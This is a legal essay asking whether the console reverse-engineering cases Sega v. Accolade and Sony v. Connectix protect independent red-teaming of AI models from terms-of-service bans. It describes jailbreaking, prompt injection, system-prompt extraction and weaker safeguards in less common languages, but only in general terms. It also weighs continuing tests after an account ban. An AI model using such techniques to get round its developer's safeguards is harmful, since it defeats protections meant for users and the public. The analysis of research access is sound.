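# Can Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix protect independent testing of AI models against terms-of-service bans?

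## How outsiders test AI models and what the terms of service forbid

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a US federal appeals court ruled on reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by examining or running it. Accolade, a games publisher, copied Sega's game code to learn how to make cartridges that would run on Sega's console. Connectix copied the built-in software of Sony's PlayStation while writing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Accolade and Connectix both won on appeal, where the court held that copying software to study it can be fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

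Researchers who test AI models also want to know how a commercial product behaves, but they face a different obstacle. The company behind the product often forbids part of their work in its terms of service, the standard contract that a user accepts to use the product. Whether the two console cases help these researchers depends on what they do and which law the company invokes.

### What testers do

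An independent tester is a researcher who tests a model without an invitation or contract from the developer. Testers send prompts, often thousands of them by script, and record the answers. To look for bias, a tester may repeat one request with a single detail changed, such as the name of a job applicant, and compare the results. Others ask for things that a model should refuse, such as help with a weapon or private facts about a real person, and count how often it complies. In red-teaming, the tester deliberately tries to make the system fail or misbehave, usually by probing its guardrails, which are the filters, hidden instructions and training steps that developers use to stop unwanted output.

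*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists what outsiders had found in released models by early 2024, including safeguards that worked less well in less widely used languages, flaws in image generators, and ways that customers could remove a model's safety training by adjusting the model. Most of the paper's contributors do such testing themselves, so they have a stake in the issue, but anyone can read the published findings.

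Testers also compare versions of a model to see whether a flaw has disappeared or a new one has appeared. They need the model to stay the same while they study it, but developers often change or retire models. Testers then publish their results, typically failure rates with a few sample answers. Longpre and colleagues found no settled custom on whether to warn the company first or publish the prompts.

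A developer's control over outside testing depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (an API) without receiving a copy. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. Researchers who do this have no account for the developer to close. In 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, most outside testing focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download, and on OpenAI's hosted models, which were popular and capable. Downloaded models still come with a licence, though. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended the user's access if the user brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation.

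Testing a hosted model differs greatly from the console cases because the tester sees only the model's answers, whereas Accolade and Connectix had the software and could take it apart. When no answer comes, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the prompt, the model declined, or the website cut the reply short.

### The terms in force in December 2026

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) impose much the same four prohibitions on individual users. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026, in effect since 1 January), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025, in effect since 8 October) and Google's general terms (2026, in effect since 30 July). It includes the terms "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to produce output that its guardrails should stop, and "prompt injection", which means slipping a model instructions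 that override its operator's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | No attempt to "discover the source code or underlying components", models included, unless the law prohibits this restriction | No attempt to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" the services, unless the law prohibits this restriction | No reverse engineering "to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information", except as the law allows |
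| Safeguards | No bypassing of "any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programmes |
| Automated use | No automatic or programmatic extraction of data or output | No access by bot or script, except with an API key or explicit permission | No automated access against the machine-readable instructions on Google's web pages |
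| Building other models | No use of output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No developing of competing products, which includes training AI models | No use of AI-generated content to develop machine learning models |

Google's reverse engineering clause is narrower than OpenAI's and Anthropic's because it depends on the purpose. A bias audit is not an attempt to extract a trade secret, so it would seem to fall outside Google's clause. It is less clear whether sending prompts and recording answers counts as reverse engineering under the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses. The exceptions for applicable law matter more in Europe than in the US because EU and UK law void some contract terms of this kind.

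The bans on bypassing safeguards restrict red-teaming more directly, and the companies' usage policies make them stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" as forbidden uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. The same document, in effect since 20 November, allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". OpenAI does not say where evaluation stops and safety testing begins. A benchmark of arithmetic or political slant looks permitted, while a study of how often the model gives dangerous advice looks forbidden unless OpenAI has asked for it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, dates to 12 November 2026, forbids users to bypass guardrails or to instruct the model to produce harmful outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic". So all three companies allow red-teaming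 but choose who does it. They defend this as protection against misuse.

The ban on bulk prompting is the easiest for testers to avoid, because they can pay for an API. Anthropic's ban on bots, for example, exempts access with an API key. But API customers agree to other restrictions. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement for these customers bars reverse engineering, bypassing safety mitigations, and extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, also in a 2025 copy, forbid attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, including their weights. Google Cloud, which serves business customers, had the broadest wording, and read literally it covers nearly everything an independent tester does. In October 2025, Google told those customers not to "test or reverse-engineer the Services in order to find limitations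 or vulnerabilities" unless their agreement expressly allowed it.

A few clauses also affect what testers can publish. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose a preview product's output to a third party, though Google exempts some named models. OpenAI's ban on training substitute models also covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies for such training, so a tester who releases a large file of raw answers, which is good scientific practice, might have to worry about who downloads it. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit any conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms", which could include publishing a critical safety study.

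### The 2024 survey and the Midjourney bans

Earlier terms were no more favourable to outside testing. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each had a public API, a programme for researchers, a bug bounty (a reward for reporting security flaws) and a safe harbour (a rule or promise that shields defined conduct from liability or penalty), and how each handled account closures. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of an appeals process. The safe harbours that existed mostly covered ordinary security problems, such as break-ins to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

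The survey is reliable on published policies, but its evidence about the effects on researchers is thinner because it comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues. They describe people who chose less sensitive subjects, delayed publication or shared results only with friends, for fear of losing an account they also needed for other work. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred altogether. It can show that some researchers held back, but not how many. The authors also knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but kept most of the details confidential to protect the people involved. They thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

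The only case the paper describes openly is the artist Reid Southen's. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested Midjourney, a hosted service that makes images from written descriptions. They reported in 2024 that it had a "visual plagiarism problem" because it returned pictures close to existing ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning, explanation or refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Starting again was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's co-authors, so this account gives the tester's side.

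Midjourney also changed its terms, warning anyone who knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this as an attempt to deter copyright research. The sentence is about infringement and does not mention research, but testing for plagiarism means getting the service to produce a near-copy, so a tester could reasonably think the threat applies to them.

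Some of this has improved since 2024. Google now lets suspended users appeal and promises notice and reasons where reasonably possible, and Anthropic refers suspended users to an appeals procedure. Anthropic also lets people who work on cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. But in their current terms, the companies concede little on testing without permission. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to "academic model safety research". Its present usage policies ban unsolicited safety testing with no exception for academics, though OpenAI can approve particular partners case by case. None of the three companies' general terms includes the remedy proposed in the survey, a voluntary safe harbour covering all good-faith testing.

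### What a developer can invoke

A developer that objects to a test can draw on five bodies of law, and a defence to one is not automatically a defence to the rest. Copyright law forbids unlicensed copying of a protected work, and fair use, the defence in *Sega* and *Connectix*, directly answers only this claim. Contract law lets the developer sue a tester for breaching the terms of service, even if the tester copied nothing. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Computer-misuse law, which in the US is chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, allows suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Trade secret law protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

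Under OpenAI's consumer terms, most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opted out in time, but OpenAI may still ask a court to order a user to stop unauthorised use. Disputes that end in arbitration don't set precedents like those Accolade and Connectix won. Anthropic requires users who break its consumer terms to cover its losses and legal fees. OpenAI has already alleged hacking in a case involving AI research, though not against an academic. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

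A company can close an account without going to court or arbitration. The thresholds are low and vary by company. OpenAI may suspend a user once it determines that the user breached its terms or could cause it "risk or harm". Anthropic may act on suspicion alone, though it may choose to warn or slow down the user instead. Google requires a material or repeated breach, or conduct that causes harm or liability. Red-teamers are also likely to be noticed. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for attempts to get round safety protections. No fair-use ruling obliges a company to keep serving a customer, and for someone in Southen's position, losing the account was the whole penalty.

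### A six-step example

Suppose that a university team does the following:

1. It accepts terms of service that forbid reverse engineering.
2. It sends 20,000 prompts to a hosted model.
3. It obtains part of the model's system prompt, the instructions that the operator gives the model and that users normally do not see.
4. The developer closes its account.
5. The team continues on a colleague's account.
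6. It publishes aggregate results with short excerpts from the model's answers.

Sending the 20,000 prompts may be allowed under the contract if the team pays for an API and asks harmless questions. Sending the same prompts by script through the consumer website would break Anthropic's rule against bots and probably OpenAI's rule against programmatic extraction. Obtaining the system prompt is riskier, because it is arguably one of the "underlying components" that OpenAI forbids users to discover. If the team got it by defeating a guardrail, it also broke the safeguards clause. A breach is harder to establish if the model output a few lines in reply to an ordinary question.

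Step 5 is the hardest to defend under the contracts. Anthropic expressly bars a banned user from continuing through another account, new or existing. It also bars others from giving that user access, so the colleague would be in breach too. OpenAI forbids users to make their accounts available to anyone else.

OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in an answer to the user who prompted it. Anthropic does the same, but "subject to your compliance with our Terms". If a team has broken those terms, any rights in the excerpts it quotes in step 6 may still belong to Anthropic, the company it is criticising.

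## The case that Sega and Connectix protect testers

Testers have better precedents on copyright than on any other law a developer can invoke. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which decided both *Sega* and *Connectix*, covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The companies that won those appeals had copied a rival's software to sell competing products, and most researchers have a more sympathetic purpose. Whether the rulings extend to AI testing depends on why the court excused the copying.

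### Sega v. Accolade

Sega made the Genesis console and licensed other companies to write games for it. Accolade considered taking a licence but decided against it because the licence would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Instead, Accolade bought a Genesis console and three Sega cartridges. The cartridges held object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs and people cannot read. Accolade's engineers wired a decompiler into the console to turn the object code back into source code that programmers can read, a process called disassembly, and printed the result.

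The engineers compared the three programs to see what they had in common. They also loaded the code back into a computer, changed it and watched what happened. They used what they learned to write a manual describing what a game needed to run on a Genesis. Accolade's employees said that the manual contained only functional descriptions and none of Sega's code, and that they wrote the Genesis versions of their games from the manual alone. Accolade later made one exception by adding a file of 20 to 25 bytes to games at least 500,000 bytes long, because a new version of the console searched each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A and would not run a game without them.

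Sega sued Accolade in October 1991. In April 1992 a district judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's code and then to recall its games. Rich Belgard wrote in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that the ruling "effectively outlawed the disassembly of computer programs". The Ninth Circuit suspended the recall within weeks and dissolved the rest of the order in August.

The appeals court in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992) rejected three of Accolade's four defences. One of the rejected defences was that intermediate copying, which means copying a work as a step towards something that contains none of the copied expression, cannot infringe. The court held that the copyright statute gives the owner control over copies at every stage, so Accolade's printouts and computer files infringed unless an exception covered them. The same applies to a tester who copies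 a program, even if the published report contains none of its code.

The fair use exception protected Accolade. The statute requires courts to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

The court found that the purpose of the copying favored Accolade. Sega pointed out that Accolade had copied for profit, which normally counts against fair use, but the court focused on the reason for the copying itself rather than the eventual sale of games. Accolade had copied only to learn what made a game compatible with the console, and copyright does not protect that information. It was not trying to avoid creative work, since it had already written most of the games for other machines. The public also benefited because more independently designed games became available for the Genesis.

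The nature of the work was the central factor, and it also favoured Accolade. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas, facts and functions free for anyone to use. People can use the ideas in most functional works without copying them, as when a reader takes a bookkeeping method from an accounting textbook. But nobody can get at the functions of object code without first making a copy. If that copy always infringed, Sega would have a "de facto monopoly" over ideas and functions that Congress had deliberately left unprotected. A company that wants a monopoly on a function has to meet the stricter standards for a patent, and Sega had no patent on the console.

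Accolade had copied entire programs, so the third fair use factor favoured Sega, but the court gave it very little weight because the final use was so limited.

On market effect, the court asked whether the copying would replace Sega's games or merely let Accolade compete with them. Players usually buy more than one game, and nothing suggested that Accolade had copied the features players see. Sega might lose some sales to a new competitor, but the court did not treat such a minor loss as a reason to refuse the fair use defence.

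Sega held that disassembly is fair use if it is "the only way to gain access to the ideas and functional elements" of a program and the person doing it has "a legitimate reason" for wanting access. The district judge had thought that Accolade could instead have physically peeled the chips apart or used a "clean room", where programmers see only a specification and never the original code. But expert evidence showed that peeling yields only a diagram of the unreadable object code, and that somebody has to disassemble the program to produce the specification for a clean room. In a footnote that both helps and limits AI testers, the court added that many programs show on screen what they do, and that an engineer studying one of those would probably not need to examine the code.

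### Sony v. Connectix

Connectix's Virtual Game Station was an emulator, a program that makes one machine behave like another. To write it, the engineers had to understand the PlayStation's built-in software, the BIOS. They bought a console, extracted the BIOS from a chip and copied it onto their computers. Then they ran it with their own imitation of the PlayStation's hardware and used a debugging program to watch the signals between the two. Every time they restarted a computer, it copied Sony's BIOS into memory again. When this observation did not explain a fault, they disassembled parts of the code.

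Connectix's engineers also wrote their own BIOS, and the finished emulator contained none of Sony's BIOS code. During development they asked Sony for technical help, but Sony declined. Sony sued in January 1999, three weeks after Connectix announced the emulator, and won an order that stopped its sale.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that order. Judge Canby, in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (2000), set out four methods of reverse engineering a program:

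1. reading about it
2. observing it in operation by using it on a computer
3. examining its instructions while it is not running
4. examining its instructions one at a time while it runs

He thought the first method was the least effective, because manuals often misdescribe the product. The other three require the engineer to load the program into a computer's memory, which copies it. With a word processor or spreadsheet, the engineer can observe the program just by looking at the screen, though this shows only the outward effect of the code. The BIOS shows nothing on screen, so Connectix needed its more elaborate setup.

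This passage comes closer than any other in the two opinions to describing what AI testers do. A researcher who sends prompts and records answers is using the second method, observation. The court saw no reason in copyright law to prefer one method to another when both require copying, so observation has the same protection as disassembly.

Sony also argued that Connectix had made more copies than it needed, because its engineers could have disassembled the whole BIOS once instead of running it day after day. The court replied that the method has to be necessary, but the number of times the engineer uses it does not matter. On Sony's theory, Connectix would have had a better defence if its staff had left their computers on overnight. The district judge had allowed studying code but not using it to develop a product. The court rejected that distinction too, because reverse engineering goes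 back and forth between the two.

Of the four factors, only the amount copied favoured the console maker, as in *Sega*. But the Supreme Court had since changed the first factor in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). It dropped the presumption that commercial copying is unfair and told courts to ask whether the new work is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose or a different character. The Ninth Circuit found the emulator "modestly transformative" because it let people play in new places and consisted of entirely new code. The court also found that the fourth factor favoured Connectix, even though Sony might lose console sales.

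### Atari v. Nintendo and the authorised copy

In a third console case from the same period, Atari lost to Nintendo after copying its code. Nintendo's console used a program called 10NES to reject unauthorised cartridges. Atari tried to work out the code by monitoring the signals between the chips, and then by peeling the chips and reading them under a microscope, but both attempts failed. In 1988 Atari's lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for Nintendo's source code, saying Atari needed it to defend an infringement case, though no such case existed. Atari used the source code to correct errors in its own transcription, and then wrote a program that unlocked the console.

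In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992), the Federal Circuit, applying Ninth Circuit law, held that Atari could lawfully peel and study chips it owned. But anyone relying on fair use "must possess an authorized copy", and Atari had obtained the source code by deception, so the defence did not cover anything copied from it. The court also found that Atari's program probably reproduced instructions unrelated to opening the lock. For both reasons, it upheld the order against Atari.

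The clearest parallel in AI is a researcher who tests leaked weights. Someone who opens an account under a false name, or keeps testing under a colleague's name after a ban, has also gained access by deception, but the comparison is looser because a hosted model offers no copy to obtain.

Later rulings have softened the *Atari* rule. A Connectix engineer had downloaded the whole Sony BIOS from the internet. The Ninth Circuit said that even if this infringed copyright, it did not justify blocking the product, because the download had played little or no part in development and damages could compensate Sony. The Supreme Court has since doubted that a copier's bad faith matters at all to fair use. A tester who lied may therefore still have a fair-use defence, but one who worked from a stolen copy is at greater risk.

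### What the Supreme Court left standing

The Supreme Court expressed that doubt in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, Oracle's programming system, so that programmers could use commands they already knew when writing for Android phones. The Court assumed that copyright covered the lines and held that Google's use was fair. It cited both console rulings with approval and went further than either, since Android contained the copied lines, while Connectix's emulator contained none of Sony's code. The Court's reasoning helps testers because it places code that serves a function further from the core of copyright than a novel, and lets a court consider what the public gains from the copying.

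*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), by contrast, went against the copier. Andy Warhol had made portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and after Warhol's death his foundation licensed one to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the licensed portrait served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs some justification beyond a new look or message.

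That weakens part of *Connectix*. The emulator did the same job as the console, and the court called it transformative largely because its code was new. A judge today would probably question Connectix harder about the purpose of its copying, and Connectix would have to answer that it could not achieve compatibility any other way. *Warhol* is less of a problem for testers, because a chatbot and an audit have plainly different purposes. The chatbot answers questions, and the audit tells people how well it does so. The Supreme Court also treated criticism aimed at the original work as a strong reason for copying it, and a safety test is aimed at the model it examines.

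### The AI-training cases

In most current litigation over AI and copyright, the AI companies are the ones claiming fair use. They copied books and articles to train their models, and they say this was an intermediate step towards a product that does not normally show the originals. Meta has cited both console rulings in its defence. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training is highly transformative. The *Bartz* ruling also resembles *Atari* in one respect, because the judge treated the training as fair but assessed Anthropic's library of pirated books separately.

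*Sega* and *Connectix* did not help the defendant in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS was a start-up whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos and took many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's research service, Westlaw. ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the district judge rejected this defence in February 2025 and distinguished *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. Those cases concerned functional computer code that a newcomer had to copy to compete, whereas ROSS did not need to copy the headnotes, which are prose.

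In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025), who later filed a brief in the appeal, called the ruling on the purpose of ROSS's use "puzzling", because the judge himself acknowledged that ROSS's system gave users judicial opinions and not headnotes. But at the appeal hearing in June 2026, one judge remarked that the console cases were about reverse engineering code, whereas ROSS already had the judicial opinions behind the headnotes and chose not to use them, according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*. ROSS also conceded that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user, as the law firm Sterne Kessler noted in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

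The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly. Some firms had already switched from Westlaw to ROSS. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that campaigns for wider access to authors' work, criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use.

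ROSS's defeat does little harm to testers' case, because they study how software functions, which was the subject of the console cases, and don't sell a substitute for it. The defeat is a serious problem for anyone who collects a model's answers to train a rival. Developers' terms also forbid that, and a company that did it while calling the work a test would look much like ROSS.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, urging the court to treat training on copyrighted text as fair use. The statement does not appear to rely on *Sega* or *Connectix*. The law firm Revera, in *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* (2026), described *Google v. Oracle* as the statement's main authority and named *Warhol*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as the other key fair-use cases. A page-by-page summary on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World,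 *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), names the same four cases. Sag likened the department's reasoning to the reverse-engineering cases, but the comparison is his own. In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick argued that a ruling against OpenAI would endanger reverse engineering.

So the government supports the console rulings at most indirectly, through *Google v. Oracle*, and its statement does not bind the judge. One argument in the statement could still help testers. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department wants courts to judge internal or intermediate copying separately from what a company later shows the public. By the same logic, courts should judge the copies on a researcher's hard drive separately from the excerpts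 in the published paper. It would be awkward for OpenAI to defend its own intermediate copying in New York and attack a university's elsewhere.

### The argument for extending the rulings to AI tests

The console cases fit best when the tester has downloaded the model. Running it copies the weights into the computer's memory, just as running Sony's BIOS copied the BIOS, and if copyright protects the weights, those copies need a defence. The tester has a good fair use argument on every factor except the amount copied.

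Copyright doesn't protect the facts a tester is trying to learn. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but explains it when asked in Zulu, that is a fact about how a system operates. The copyright statute excludes any "process, system, method of operation" from protection, and the Supreme Court has long held that facts can't be copyrighted. The wording of a particular answer might contain copyrightable expression, but the finding is a pattern across thousands of answers, and a tester can report it without reprinting them.

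No one can learn such facts without running the model. Accolade could turn object code into instructions that a programmer can read, but no known method lets a researcher predict everything a model will say from the billions of numbers that make up its weights. The developer's own test reports are a partial substitute, but they can be inaccurate, as the *Connectix* court noted manuals often are. The necessity test concerns the method and not the number of copies, so sending 20,000 prompts needs no more justification than sending 20.

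Neither court treated the owner's cooperation as an alternative means of access that would defeat the defence. Sega offered licences, which Accolade turned down, and Connectix asked Sony for help and got none. An AI developer might similarly argue that testers have another route because they can apply for permission. It would be strange for that to defeat the defence, since the owner could then decide who could study its product and on what conditions.

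Most testers also have a better purpose than Accolade or Connectix had. The statute gives criticism, news reporting, scholarship and research as examples of fair use, and a bias audit could be any of these. Neither court decided whether safety testing is a "legitimate reason", because compatibility was the only reason before it. But the *Sega* court also wrote more generally of "good reason for studying or examining the unprotected aspects" of a program. Finding out whether a product gives dangerous advice seems at least as good a reason as making a game compatible with a console.

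The market factor may be the strongest for testers, because a paper about a chatbot does not substitute for the chatbot. A damning paper may well drive away the developer's customers, but the Supreme Court explained in *Campbell* that copyright does not count this kind of loss. A harsh theatre review, for example, can drive away audiences without infringing the play. Connectix sold a direct alternative to the PlayStation and still won on this factor.

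These arguments rest on the concern about hidden facts that decided *Sega*. The *Atari* court said that an author cannot gain patent-like protection by putting an idea "in an unintelligible format" and then suing people who try to understand it. An AI model is among the least intelligible formats engineers have produced. If running a model to study it infringed copyright, its developer could use a law meant to protect expression to control what the public learns about the model's errors and biases.

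The argument should also hold for a hosted model, perhaps more easily. If copyright law permits someone to copy a whole program to learn how it works, it should not forbid learning the same thing from a model's answers alone. It is a separate question whether such a tester copies anything that needs a defence, and the US Copyright Office has made only a conditional finding of fair use on it.

The same reasoning limits what testers may take. The *Sega* footnote suggests that there is no need to copy a program's underlying code when its behaviour is visible on screen, and the *Atari* court required any copying of protected expression to be "strictly necessary". A team measuring bias in a chatbot's answers doesn't need its weights and usually doesn't need its system prompt, but it has a much better reason to look at the prompt if it wants to know whether hidden instructions cause the bias. Even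 then, quoting the relevant lines would be easier to defend than publishing the whole prompt.

### What neither console case involved

Accolade and Connectix bought their consoles, and neither opinion mentions a contract that forbade the companies to study them. The appeals dealt only with copyright and trademark, so the court never had to decide whether a customer can give up the right to reverse engineer by clicking "I agree".

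The *Atari* court said the right to study a work belongs to a person "in rightful possession of a copy", and a user of a hosted model does not possess one. When Sega introduced its four-letter lock, Accolade's engineers found the code they needed by studying cartridges that Sega had already sold. Once a developer changes or retires a hosted model, a tester has no earlier copy to study.

Sega could not take back Accolade's console, and Sony could not switch off Connectix's PlayStation, so both had to sue to stop the work. Fair use was a defense to those suits. Connectix won its appeal, but the court never suggested that Sony should have helped it. A tester who wants a closed account reopened is therefore asking for more than Connectix got.

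Atari was the only one of the three companies that copied to have signed a contract with the console maker. Nintendo's licence limited Atari to five new games a year and strictly controlled its access to the lock program. But Nintendo won its order on copyright grounds, so the court could approve Atari's work on the peeled chips without deciding whether a licence could have forbidden it.

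## The case that developers may set the terms of access

Sega sold its consoles and then tried to stop a buyer from studying one, whereas the developer of a hosted model never hands over a copy. The developer can therefore argue that it runs a service and may decide who uses it and for what. Developers also worry about security, misuse and rivals.

### The owner's right to choose its users

US businesses can generally turn customers away unless a particular rule, such as anti-discrimination law, forbids it. Anthropic, for example, sells no commercial access to Claude in China, citing national security. On this view, a tester who wants answers from Claude is asking Anthropic for a service, and Anthropic may refuse without showing that the test would harm anyone. If that is right, it supports a ban on all unapproved testing, including harmless tests such as an arithmetic quiz.

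But AI developers sell to the general public, and their customers have an interest in how the product behaves. Magazines that review washing machines often buy them anonymously, because a manufacturer that knows about the test could supply an unusually good one. A developer could likewise give an approved tester's account a better-behaved version of the model.

Ownership also justifies fewer powers than companies claim in their terms of service. It is a reason to let a company close an account, but not to let it sue over answers it has already supplied or restrict a paper about them. OpenAI doesn't apply the argument in full, since it allows benchmarking.

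### Telling a tester from an attacker

A developer cannot see the motive behind a prompt. A red-teamer testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent types much the same words as someone who wants to make one. Bulk testing raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of the kind of prompt that rival companies had sent to Claude, an ordinary request for careful data analysis. It looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

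Anthropic listed three signs of such a campaign: huge volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and subjects that are valuable for training a model. A bias audit that sends the same job application under thousands of different names would show the first two. A user's claim to be a researcher doesn't rule out a campaign either. Anthropic said people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, so it had tightened the checks on all three.

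The same post also weakens the argument. Anthropic didn't have to rely on the prompts, because it used IP addresses, shared payment methods and other account data to attribute each campaign to a company "with high confidence", and it traced some accounts to individual researchers. If it can identify people who are hiding, it can surely check a university team that gives its real name and describes its study in advance.

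So the difficulty of identifying testers is a good reason to make them register, but a weaker reason to let the developer reject any study it dislikes. Prior approval is easier to justify when a test seeks help with biological weapons or a serious cyberattack, because a genuine university address is little evidence that the team will keep the results safe.

### Copying a model through its answers

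Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

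OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defences. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the same committee in April that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation in breach of their terms.

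The companies describe unauthorized distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Anthropic argues that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so abilities useful for bioweapons or hacking could spread without them. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a similar point, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Still, it is unclear where such distillation ends and standard industry practice begins, a question Fortune (2026) raised.

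This is a strong argument for forbidding people to train rival models on a model's answers, which the terms already do in a separate clause. It could also justify limits on volume and on publishing large files of raw answers, but it doesn't justify a ban on testing. The smallest of the three campaigns, DeepSeek's, involved more than 150,000 exchanges, over seven times as many as the university team's 20,000 prompts, and the team isn't training a rival model. The companies Anthropic accused had also lied to get their accounts, so a ban on testing is unlikely to have stopped them and is more likely to stop a university whose lawyers check the contract.

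### Dangerous answers and other people's data

When a red-teaming test succeeds, it produces the text that the guardrail was meant to prevent. The tester then has to store that text safely, and if the prompt is published, anyone may be able to use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Privacy tests pose a similar problem. A researcher who checks whether a model will reveal a stranger's home address may obtain the address, even though the stranger never agreed to take part.

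OpenAI treats some testing as hazardous even when it has invited the tester. The company said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had given biology and cybersecurity testers versions of its models with and without safety measures. It required strict security for the most sensitive access, such as to a "helpful-only" model that answers any request.

Outside evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole one of its API keys and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

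The stolen key only worked on public models, though. An unreleased model without safeguards is a new danger no matter who gets it, while a tester of the ordinary product gets answers that any other customer could get with the same prompt. The risk from testing the ordinary product justifies rules about storing results, removing personal details and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publication. It could also justify not publishing the most dangerous prompts. None of these rules requires testers to get the company's permission before they start.

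### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The companies offer access by agreement as an alternative to unapproved testing. OpenAI has done this since the launch of GPT-4, using confidentiality agreements and usually offering payment that doesn't depend on the results. Contract excerpts it published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. But one excerpt lets non-commercial researchers publish what they find in models already available to the public.

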